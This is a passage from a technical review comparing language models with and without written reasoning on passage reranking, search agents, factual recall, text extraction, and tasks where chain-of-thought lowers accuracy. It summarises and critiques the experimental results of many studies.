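They also tried to restore the middle scores by sampling eight chains for each passage and averaging the results. This raised the reasoning reranker's score from 27.8 to 30.7 on BRIGHT, nearly level with the direct reranker, but only from 57.4 to 59.2 on MS MARCO, where the direct reranker scored 62.4. All-or-nothing scores may therefore explain most of the loss on BRIGHT but less than half of it on MS MARCO. Averaging can also cancel random mistakes, so these shares may be too high. Sampling eight chains for each of 100 passages also means generating a lot of text for one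 search.

Jedidi and colleagues suggest training on graded labels instead of true-or-false ones. *TFRank* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with labels from 0 to 4. Its training data also included explanations by DeepSeek-R1, and a marker at the end of each prompt indicated whether the model should reason. The final score is the average of the probability of "yes" and one quarter of the expected grade.

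Reasoning didn't help even when the model graded documents. On BRIGHT, with candidates from keyword search, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of TFRank scored 15.6 when it answered directly and 10.5 when it reasoned first. The original keyword ranking scored 13.7. The scores TFRank gave documents were again more tightly bunched when it reasoned, probably because once its reasoning settles on a grade, it is nearly certain to output that grade. Unlike the smallest model in Jedidi and colleagues' experiment, this one was trained to answer both ways, which may be why it did so much better without reasoning.

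The explanations were still useful in training. When Fan and colleagues left them out, the model's direct score fell from 15.6 to 14.5. They think the model trained with explanations had internalised the reasoning, though it may also simply have learned more about why each passage deserved its grade. The difference of about a point is small. Leaving out the exercises in comparing several passages lowered the score more, by 2.6 points.

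### Ranking passages as a list

A listwise reranker reads several passages together and writes out their order. It gives no separate scores that could cluster near 1. It also has more to work out, since 20 passages make 190 pairs to compare. *REARANK* and *ReasonRank*, two listwise systems whose developers report gains from reasoning, rank 20 passages at a time. They start at the bottom of the 100 candidates and shift up by ten each time, so that a good passage can move up from one group to the next.

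In *REARANK*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on how much it improved the order of the passages. They needed only 179 annotated questions because they drew many sets of passages for each. In *ReasonRank*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on about 13,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and rankings, then used reinforcement learning. Both teams tested their rerankers with and without reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues also tested the general model Qwen3-32B both ways.

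| Reranker | Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | MS MARCO | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | BEIR (mixed search tasks) | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | BRIGHT | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| REARANK | MS MARCO | 68.2 | 72.0 |
| REARANK | BEIR | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| REARANK | BRIGHT | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| ReasonRank, before reinforcement learning | BRIGHT | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| ReasonRank, after reinforcement learning | BRIGHT | 33.6 | 35.7 |

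The two systems' BRIGHT scores aren't comparable, because ReasonRank started from a much better list. The scores within each system still help explain why these results differ from those for pointwise rerankers.

Reasoning doesn't seem to hurt when a model ranks a list of documents instead of scoring each passage separately, but it doesn't always help. Qwen3-32B did about equally well with its thinking on or off, and ReasonRank gained almost nothing from reasoning until after reinforcement learning. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes reasoning across the field as generally successful for lists but worse than direct scoring for single passages.

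Harder questions don't consistently benefit more from reasoning. REARANK gained the most on ordinary web searches and the least on BRIGHT. Liu and colleagues report that ReasonRank's lead over other systems shrinks on BEIR, where the questions are simpler. It scored 54.4 there, against 54.1 for RankZephyr, an older reranker that doesn't reason. But the systems in these comparisons differ in more than whether they reason.

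Training is the best explanation of the three. Instructions to reason raised the score of REARANK's base model on web searches by only 0.4 points before reinforcement learning, but by almost 4 points afterwards. ReasonRank's gain rose from 0.2 to 2.1 points. Models can apparently learn to reason in ways that improve a ranking, but prompting alone doesn't reliably make them do it. Zhang and colleagues also had REARANK rank passages for the same biology questions 50 times, and found no clear relation between the length of its reasoning and the quality of the ranking.

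The evidence from ReasonRank is stronger than that from REARANK. Zhang and colleagues turned off REARANK's reasoning with a prompt it hadn't been trained on, which may have made its direct rankings worse. Liu and colleagues trained a separate version of ReasonRank to rank directly, with its own round of reinforcement learning. They conclude that explicit reasoning is essential for ranking lists, but "useful" would be more accurate, because the direct version still raised the starting list's score from 30.6 to 33.6. That version was also trained on rankings that DeepSeek-R1 had reached by reasoning, so it benefited indirectly from written reasoning.

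The choice of training questions mattered more than the reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained ReasonRank only on web searches, its score on BRIGHT fell to 30.1, slightly below the starting list's score. Jedidi and colleagues trained all their rerankers only on web searches, which may have lowered their scores on BRIGHT both with and without reasoning. But about 40 percent of ReasonRank's training questions came from the same StackExchange sites as BRIGHT's, and some of its training passages came from BRIGHT's own collections, so it may do less well on other tests.

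Another approach keeps the reasoning but drops the final true-or-false judgment. In *Re3Rank* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026), a model writes out its reasoning about the question and all the candidate passages. A second component then scores each passage by how much attention it receives from the reasoning tokens. These scores are continuous, so a passage can be rated somewhat relevant. Across nine tests, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 3.1 points higher than the best of 11 other rerankers. This fits the idea that the true-or-false judgment causes much of the damage, although those rerankers also differ from *Re3Rank* in other ways.

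Ranking lists also reduces the computation needed for reasoning. ReasonRank writes one chain of reasoning for 20 passages, and Liu and colleagues found it 2 to 2.7 times as fast as a pointwise reranker of the same size that writes a chain for each. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) tries to reduce the computation further by ranking lists with minimal reasoning. It keeps some reasoning on the view that models that rank directly may struggle with questions that need several steps or fine comparisons.

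### Reading more or reasoning more

A system with limited compute can reason more about a few passages or look quickly at many. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, in *Rerank Before You Reason*, compared the two approaches on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions that a model answers by repeatedly searching a fixed collection of documents. Their rerankers were OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, set to low or medium reasoning effort. Both settings include some reasoning, so the experiment measures the value of extra reasoning.

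They first searched with the original questions and scored the top five results. Before reranking, the nDCG@5 was 19.7.

| Passages reranked | 20b, low effort | 20b, medium effort | 120b, low effort | 120b, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 | 29.8 |
| 20 | 32.3 | 34.4 | 35.7 | 36.6 |
| 50 | 35.9 | 39.9 | 44.1 | 46.1 |

More reasoning effort always helped, and it helped the smaller model more, especially when there were many passages to rank. But ranking more passages helped more than increasing effort. The smaller model did better with 50 passages at low effort than with 20 at medium effort.

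For the full task, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin chose low effort for reranking, partly because the queries a model writes during a search are usually simpler than the original question. With gpt-oss-20b searching at high effort, reranking 50 passages raised the share of correct answers from 41.4 to 56.0 percent. A reranker with only 0.6 billion parameters, which scored each passage by the probability of "yes" and wrote no reasoning, raised it to 52.9 percent. At lower search efforts, the small reranker achieved about 70 percent of the larger one's gain. The remaining difference may be due to its much smaller size rather than its lack of reasoning.

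### A slow planner and a fast judge

In *JevGPT*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) build a complete search system around this division of labour. Their System Two is GPT-5.5, a reasoning model that plans the searches and writes the answer. Their System One is Jev, a model that answers narrow questions with probabilities and writes no text. It can estimate how likely a passage is to have a certain property, choose among options or give a grade.

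After a search, the planner writes up to six questions about missing information. Jev estimates the probability that each stretch of a document addresses each question. If the probability is at least 0.5, Jev picks the most likely block, and sometimes a second one. The planner receives the original passages, not a summary. While the planner continues, Jev also checks up to 60 results from each search against clues from the original question and passes on the most promising documents.

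In one case, JevGPT's planner had identified a village as Ancrum and still had to find its by-name. A rival system answered with a phrase from the local heritage society's home page, "a small village with a big history". JevGPT's planner specifically requested a by-name or nickname, and Jev found a sentence on a page about another town, Jedburgh, that gives Ancrum's by-name as "Little Lovely". Before Jev read that page, the planner had already turned a puzzle with several clues into a question that one sentence could answer, whereas a reranker on BRIGHT gets the original question and has to make the connection itself.

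On BrowseComp-Plus, JevGPT answered 90.48 percent of the questions correctly with an average of 9.13 searches. The next best system, Reason-ColBERT, reached 90.00 percent with 16.36 searches. The difference in accuracy is only four questions out of 830, but JevGPT was also faster (92 seconds per question compared with 136) and cost less (67 cents compared with $1.61).

Sun and colleagues started with a simpler system, Pi-Serini, and added one component at a time to find out where the improvement came from. They ran these tests with a cheaper planner, GPT-5.6 Terra, on half the questions.

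| System | Correct answers (%) | Searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-Serini, in which the planner reads documents itself | 72.05 | 9.29 | $0.09 |
| With better keyword search | 79.52 | 8.70 | $0.08 |
| With Jev finding passages for the planner's questions | 81.20 | 7.17 | $0.15 |
| With Jev also checking further results on its own | 86.51 | 5.72 | $0.19 |

About half of the 14.5-point improvement came from better keyword search, before Jev was used at all. Most of the rest came from the last step, in which Jev reads many documents that the planner might never have opened. As in Sharifymoghaddam and Lin's experiment, the gain seems to have come from reading more. These shares may depend on the order in which the components were added, because each builds on the ones before it. On NeuCLIRBench, a separate test of document ranking, better keyword search made almost no difference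 and Jev's judgments brought the largest gain.

Jev never writes any reasoning, and no version tested on BrowseComp-Plus replaces it with a reasoning model. The results there show that fast selection is good enough for a very accurate system, but not whether reasoning about the documents would add anything.

Sun and colleagues tried a reasoning model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, in place of Jev to judge documents on the 105 topics of NeuCLIRBench. They used four settings for how many results to check automatically. The final rankings were about equally good, with an nDCG@20 of 53.4 to 55.1 for Jev and 53.0 to 53.6 for GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, each topic took more than four times as long, and the judgments cost at least $1.74 instead of less than 2 cents. This is the closest JevGPT comes to testing whether selection needs reasoning, but it compares two different models. The planner also orders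 the final list, so it could have corrected some of the judge's mistakes in both versions.

JevGPT doesn't lead on every collection. On 423 questions over more than 553 million documents, it answered 93.4 percent correctly, while RISE, whose planner filters documents with command-line tools, answered 95.3 percent correctly. When Sun and colleagues gave JevGPT's planner a similar text filter, it reached 96.0 percent. With so many documents, it evidently helps to filter them before Jev reads any.

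*Mnemon* (Wang, 2026) uses the same division for the memory of an AI assistant, which has to find the relevant parts of months of conversation. A language model writes the searches, because writing them requires anticipating how a past message was worded. Jev then judges whether each message found is needed for the reply and whether a later message has made it out of date. If Jev finds nothing that meets a need, the language model may write a new search.

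Wang also had two language models, gpt-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, do Jev's task on 14,359 stretches of conversation, 1,004 of which contained the evidence for an answer. Given a random stretch with evidence and a random one without, Jev scores the one with evidence higher 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 90.0 percent for DeepSeek and 85.3 percent for gpt-4.1-mini. Jev was also 3 to 11 times as fast. Wang concludes that judging belongs to System 1, but the experiment compares a specialised model with general ones, rather than the same model with and without reasoning.

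Jev is poor at counting, arithmetic, comparing dates and linking several facts, so Wang leaves these tasks to the slower models. For example, Jev can judge whether a message gives the date of a trip, but the answering model has to work out which of two trips came first.

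## Recalling a fact and extracting an answer from a text

A model can answer a question from the right document, once a search system has found it, or from what the model learned in training. Neither task seems to need written reasoning if the model either has the answer or doesn't.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues apply this idea to stored facts in their instructions to the three models that sorted their tasks. They wrote that on a System 1 task, a model with the relevant knowledge "will almost never fail", and a model without it "cannot recover by reasoning". They used this as a rule for labelling tasks and didn't test whether it is true. Their results fit it loosely. A model's rating of its own effort was usually the best predictor of mistakes on reasoning tasks, while ratings of confidence and ability were more often the best predictors on recall tasks. But these results don't show whether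 reasoning would have prevented the mistakes.

*Post-Reasoning* (2026) makes the milder claim that thinking often helps little on simple factual questions and sometimes makes the answers worse. The claim is based on a benchmark that includes 72 domains in which thinking adds little or nothing.

Both claims are about recall. Neither covers extraction, in which a model takes the answer from a passage in front of it.

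### One question asked two ways

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on.

Now suppose the prompt also contains a short biography with the years of Pennington's birth, her doctorate and her entry into the Hall of Fame. The model no longer needs to have stored the date. It has to find the right year in the text and copy it, which it could do even if it had never come across Pennington in training. If the biography misprinted the year as 2017, a model that extracts well would answer 2017.

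A model recalling a fact has to get it from its weights, whereas a model extracting an answer from a text relies on its weights for the general skill of matching a question to a sentence. Reasoning could help with one task and not the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### Facts that a model stores but can't reach

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model either has a fact or lacks it. They tested 13 models in two ways on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

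The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the article up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without thinking. It passed if it was right more than half the time on either task. They tested whether the model could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article. Two followed the order of the article and two reversed it, as in "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" (Oasis). The model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

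The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, but only 11 to 12 percent with thinking. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 percent of those that had failed the storage test.

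So a model can store a fact and still be unable to produce it on request. The definitions exaggerate how often this happens, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as not recalled after one failure. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of the four questions, it would pass all four only 66 percent of the time.

Two further comparisons don't depend on this difference in strictness. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. But it could directly recall only 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Thinking added 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. GPT-5 also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, and thinking helped more with the reversed ones. When the questions came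 with answer options, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the models, so the models could evidently recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

*Think Before You Link* (2026) reports a less favourable result for rare facts in entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base. Without a search tool, thinking models and ordinary "instruct" models did about equally well on rare entities. With a search tool, the thinking models did much better, although they searched less often. The two kinds of model differ in their training, and entity linking is a different task from answering questions, but the result is a reason not to expect thinking to help models recall every rare fact.

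### What thinking adds to a simple question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions about who wrote a book, who married whom, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. About 90 percent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and all of the EntityQuestions ones require only one fact to answer.

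They sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 5 of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 5 percent, pass@10 is 42 percent and pass@100 is 100 percent.

Comparing different values of k helps show whether reasoning makes a model produce a right answer more often or lets it find one it didn't produce before. Suppose reasoning raises the number of right answers to one question from 40 to 80 in 100 attempts. Pass@1 doubles, but pass@100 is 100 percent either way, because the model could already find the answer. If reasoning raises the number from 0 to 5 on another question, pass@1 rises by only 5 percentage points, but pass@100 goes from 0 to 100 percent.

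Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and the advantage often grew with k, so reasoning did more than raise the probability of answers that were already likely. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k.

The gains were no larger on the questions labelled in SimpleQA-Verified as needing reasoning or several steps. There were few such questions, so the comparison is imprecise, but it provides no evidence that breaking questions into parts explains the gains. Gekhman and colleagues also found that weaker models benefited more, but they measured the benefit as a percentage of the score without reasoning. This favours weak models because a rise from 10 to 20 counts as 100 percent, while a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 20 percent.

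Some of the improvement might come from models attempting more questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer more than 58 percent of questions with thinking off, and gave more wrong answers with thinking on. A model that attempts more questions can become more accurate overall without recalling facts any better. This is less of a concern for Calderon and colleagues' results, because they excluded refusals and other answers they couldn't grade, which together made up less than 5 percent of responses.

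### Extra computation and related facts

Why should reasoning help when there is nothing to work out? Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One explanation is that the model benefits from the additional passes through the network, whatever it writes. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had it answer again. They also tried the sentence once, to check whether reasoning mode alone improved its answers. The long filler worked better than the short one, so the extra computation helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, results improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and declined from about 4,000.

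The other explanation is that the model writes down related facts, which make the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, after the effect in people where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall. They extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They turned reasoning off and added the short list of remaining facts to the prompt. The model did much better with these facts than with meaningless text of the same length, and they recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from reasoning.

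For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. When reasoning, it listed all ten kings. When given the facts from that list except the one about the tenth king, it answered correctly with reasoning off. When given filler instead, it named the seventh king. This case involves some counting as well as recall. It also resembles the chains of neighbouring variables in Prystawski and colleagues' experiments, since a text that mentions the tenth king probably mentions the ninth.

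Some lists still contained the answer, because the filter left in facts that mentioned it without linking it to the question. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less than before, but still clearly more than the filler.

The next table shows the percentage chance that a single answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash is correct. The last three rows exclude 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second.

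| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Filler as long as the original reasoning | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning on | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only reasoning that recalls facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Only reasoning whose recalled facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

On a single attempt, filler accounts for at least three quarters of the gain from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to recalled facts, but they base this on the whole range of pass@k. The content of the reasoning seems to matter most for answers the model rarely finds.

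Recalled facts can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in every piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time when all the recalled facts were correct and 26.4 percent of the time when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, so these figures overstate the harm from false facts. Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, and the harm looks much smaller but remains. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. They didn't insert the false facts, so some attempts may have gone wrong from the start and produced both a false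 fact and a wrong answer.

The last row of the table shows how much a model could gain by avoiding false facts. Checking each fact on the web isn't yet a practical way to do this, because a system that can do so could look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding correct intermediate facts during training.

### Teaching a model to recall better

Developers mostly train models to reason on mathematics and programming, which may not teach them to recall facts well. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of questions that the models answered without documents. They compared the models' usual reasoning with an empty thinking block and with an added instruction to think step by step. A second model extracted one answer from each response, and that answer counted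 as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Questions | Empty thinking | Usual reasoning | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Natural Questions | 24.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Natural Questions | 23.1 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
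| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural Questions | 6.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA | not tested | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Natural Questions | not tested | 57.0 | 58.1 |

The instruction helped every time, but only by 0.8 points on average. On competition mathematics, it slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models, and Ma and Hewitt conclude that the models already reason about as well as they can on those problems. The exception is GPT-5.2, whose mathematics score rose by 1.2 points, more than either of its recall scores did.

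The average difference between empty thinking and the usual reasoning is much larger, at 6.9 points. Some of it may come from forcing these models to skip a step they always take. Gekhman and colleagues' models have a built-in switch for reasoning, so their comparison is fairer.

Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, rewarding correct answers. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. On Natural Questions, which it hadn't trained on, it rose from 30.7 to 34.9 percent. The share of answers that exactly matched the accepted wording rose far more, from 36.5 to 63.6 percent on TriviaQA, so the model had also learned how to phrase its answers. On SimpleQA, the improvement from 3.5 to 4.1 percent was too small to rule out chance.

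Training on the model's own successful reasoning, without reinforcement learning, helped less, bringing the TriviaQA score to 63.8 percent. But it isn't clear that reinforcement learning improved the reasoning. The reasoning grew only slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and when the trained model succeeded where the original had failed, it often named the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the right reasoning for recall is whatever text helps the model recall the fact, even if it doesn't look like reasoning to a person.

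### Splitting accuracy into knowledge and reasoning

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) try to measure separately how much knowledge and reasoning contribute to a model's answers. Their "fast thinking" prompt tells the model to output only one letter, while their "slow thinking" prompt asks for lengthy analysis, checking and revision before the solution. They use accuracy with the fast prompt as their measure of knowledge, and call the difference between slow and fast accuracy "reasoning adjustment".

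The adjustment is the same quantity as the reasoning gain. Yang and colleagues also report the share of wrong fast answers that reasoning corrects and the share of right fast answers that it makes wrong, which they call overthinking.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on MMLU and grouped its subjects into 13 fields. On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It made no difference in psychology and sociology, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. The researchers argue that models fail in history and political science because they lack knowledge, and that reasoning adds noise without supplying the missing knowledge.

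The pattern may depend on whether a model was trained to reason or only prompted to. When prompted to reason, Qwen 32B gained 3.8 points in philosophy and lost 2.3 in law. QwQ 32B, a related model trained to reason, gained 19.7 points in philosophy and 10.5 in law.

Larger models had much better fast accuracy but only slightly larger gains from reasoning. Between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, fast accuracy rose by 25.6 points and the gain from reasoning rose by 5.4. The paper's conclusion mistakenly states the reverse of what its abstract and figures show. Yang and colleagues also found that larger models change far fewer right answers to wrong ones when they reason, and they describe these models as more prudent.

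Lucky guesses could explain this more simply. Suppose a model knows some answers, guesses the rest from four options, and guesses those again when it answers a second time. If its fast accuracy is a, then even without reasoning it will get a share (1 − a)/(4a) of its right answers wrong the second time and correct a quarter of its wrong ones. The last column of the table gives the share of right answers lost in this way.

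| Model | Fast accuracy (%) | Slow accuracy (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Spoiled by fresh guesses alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | 29.9 | 32.8 | 21 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 33.9 | 6.8 | 6 |
| LLaMA 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 | 46 |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 38.1 | 7.2 | 6 |

This calculation is rough, because real guesses are neither random nor independent. But it suggests that larger models change fewer right answers to wrong ones mostly because fewer of their right answers were guesses. Asking for the fast answer twice would show how many answers change without any reasoning.

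The findings on recall create a bigger problem for the split between knowledge and reasoning. If a model has stored a fact but can produce it only after thinking, Yang and colleagues' method counts the fact as missing knowledge and its recovery as reasoning. In mathematics, the method can make the opposite mistake by counting a short calculation done within the model's layers as knowledge. The gain is still a valid measure of what written steps add, but it doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning.

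Yang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity under the two prompts. Activity was similar in the lower layers and different in the higher ones, so they conclude that knowledge is located mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But the higher layers prepare the next token, and the two prompts lead to very different next tokens, so activity there would differ even if both kinds of answer used the same knowledge in the same way.

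Their results by subject are easier to reconcile with those of Gekhman and colleagues. MMLU lists the right answer among the options, and Calderon and colleagues found that models can recognise answers they can't produce. Thinking may therefore help little on a history question with four options, but it could help on the same question without them.

### Extracting an answer from a text

There is much less evidence on extraction. Few experiments test models with and without reasoning on a task of only finding a stated answer and copying it. Most of the tasks tested also involve inference, counting or images.

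Reasoning seems to add little when the answer is in one place. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, turned off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on the American law school admission test. Accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning questions rather than reading comprehension. But the reading questions are multiple choice and often require inference, and both models got about 98 percent of them right with thinking on. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) finds a similar division for questions about images of documents. Thinking helped with charts that required calculation, but it helped less, and sometimes hurt, when the model only had to extract information. The paper attributes the losses to details the model invented while overthinking.

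The largest comparison, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical texts. It compared a prompt that asked only for the answer with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning first. With reasoning, 82 of the models scored lower on average. Even strong models lost a little, with Gemini 2.5 Flash dropping 1.6 points and GPT-4o dropping 3.5. The losses were smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the record.

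Those tasks include diagnosis, coding and summarising as well as extracting diseases and events, so the average doesn't measure extraction alone. Extraction tasks also need answers in a strict format, which a model may be more likely to break after a long explanation. By contrast, *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) reports that, for descriptions of symptoms such as when a pain began, explicit reasoning steps were useful for extracting complex items. But the paper recommends giving the model the steps and describes ordinary chain-of-thought as too simple for the task, so it doesn't directly contradict Wu and colleagues.

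Thinking helps more when a model has to find many things. *IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026) tests how well Qwen 3.5 Plus extracts the attributes of industrial products from pictures. With a single image, thinking raised the share of attributes it found from 70.5 to 79.7 percent, and more of its answers were correct. The paper suggests that thinking helps the model list attributes more exhaustively, although the number it listed rose by only 1 percent. With several images per product, turning thinking off raised the share found by 1.1 points. The difficulty there may be finding the right image, which thinking didn't help with.

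*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the gains. It tested how well a Qwen and a Gemma model count items in long texts, and both did better with thinking. A thinking model can extract one item, add it to a written list that tracks what it has already found, and move on to the next, while a model that answers directly has to gather all the items at once. When the experimenters disabled the attention components that seemed to look up each item, the thinking models got worse at naming the next one. Disabling the same number of random components did less damage.

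*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tests models on questions about a long text that they receive in pieces. Thinking improved results overall, with gains of 15.4 percent on questions that link several passages and 8.0 percent on counting questions. Much of the larger gain probably comes from the need to combine facts from different places, as it does when a model links facts stored in its weights.

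Extraction also requires a model to keep to the text. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) tests whether models can write longer answers using only the facts they are given. Three models with 32 billion parameters did better with thinking on nearly every task. However, the non-thinking mode's settings penalised repeated words, which could make copying from a text harder regardless of reasoning.

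When a question asks for a fact, keeping to the text helps only if the text is right. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) tested models on questions with helpful, irrelevant or misleading information added to the prompt. Thinking raised Qwen's accuracy by 9.9 points with no added information, 7 to 8 points with helpful information, and only 2 to 3 points with misleading information. It lowered Hunyuan's accuracy when the prompt contained two misleading texts. The questions had correct answers independent of the added text, so following misleading text counted as a mistake. In a pure extraction task, such as reporting the misprinted year in Pennington's biography, following the text would be correct.

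## Tasks on which written reasoning lowers accuracy

On some tasks, a model answers more accurately when it doesn't write out its reasoning first. The rerankers that ordered passages worse after reasoning are one example, and such losses are a reason to build systems that skip reasoning on some questions. Accuracy can fall because the model has to describe a pattern that is hard to put into words, builds on an early mistake, or reaches the right answer and then abandons it. The model may also run out of tokens or give an answer that the marking program can't read. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these causes, but experimenters can separate them by changing one part of the reasoning at a time.

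| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Words fit the pattern badly | Replace the reasoning with filler, or correct the written description | Filler does little harm, and the correction restores accuracy |
| Mistakes build up | Correct an early step, or vary the number of steps | The correction helps, and long chains do worse even when complete |
| The model abandons a right answer | Force an answer at several points in the reasoning | Early answers are right more often than final ones |
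| The response is unfinished or unreadable | Raise the token limit and count invalid answers | The loss disappears among complete, valid answers |

### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they think in words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) adapted six of these tasks for language models. Models also did worse with chain-of-thought on three of them, which involved artificial grammars, faces, and categories with exceptions.

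An artificial grammar is a set of rules about which letters can follow which. Suppose every word starts with T and ends at its first S. Either P or X can follow a T, P or V, and either V or S can follow an X. TXS, TPPXS and TPXVPXS all belong to this grammar. TPXTPXS differs from the third word by only one letter, but it doesn't belong because T can't follow X. Someone who tries to put the pattern into words might notice that every word starts with T and ends in XS, which is also true of TPXTPXS.

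People can often tell which words fit an artificial grammar without being able to explain why, and they do worse when experimenters ask them to put their reasons into words. Liu and colleagues generated 100 artificial grammars to test a model on this task. For each grammar, they showed the model 15 words and asked it to classify 44 new ones, half of which had one wrong letter.

In the face task, the model saw a photograph and had to find the same person among five others. All the faces matched the same description of age, hair, eye colour and other features, so a verbal description couldn't identify the right one. In the third task, the model learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. The model went through the list until it got all ten right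 or had made 15 passes.

The table shows the change from direct answers to chain-of-thought. Guessing would give 50 percent on the grammars and 20 percent on the faces.

| Model | Grammars (% correct) | Faces (% correct) | Vehicles (passes needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 → 64.4 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 → 62.7 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 → 67.7 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
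| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 → 62.0 | 66.0 → 54.6 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 → 57.1 | not tested | not tested |

Three other Llama models lost about 2 points each on the grammars, and two InternVL2 models lost 2 to 3 points on the faces, where their accuracy was already below chance. The largest difference was on a subset of the grammar problems, where the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 percent and GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0 percent. GPT-4o's own loss of 23 points is better evidence because it compares the same model with and without written reasoning.

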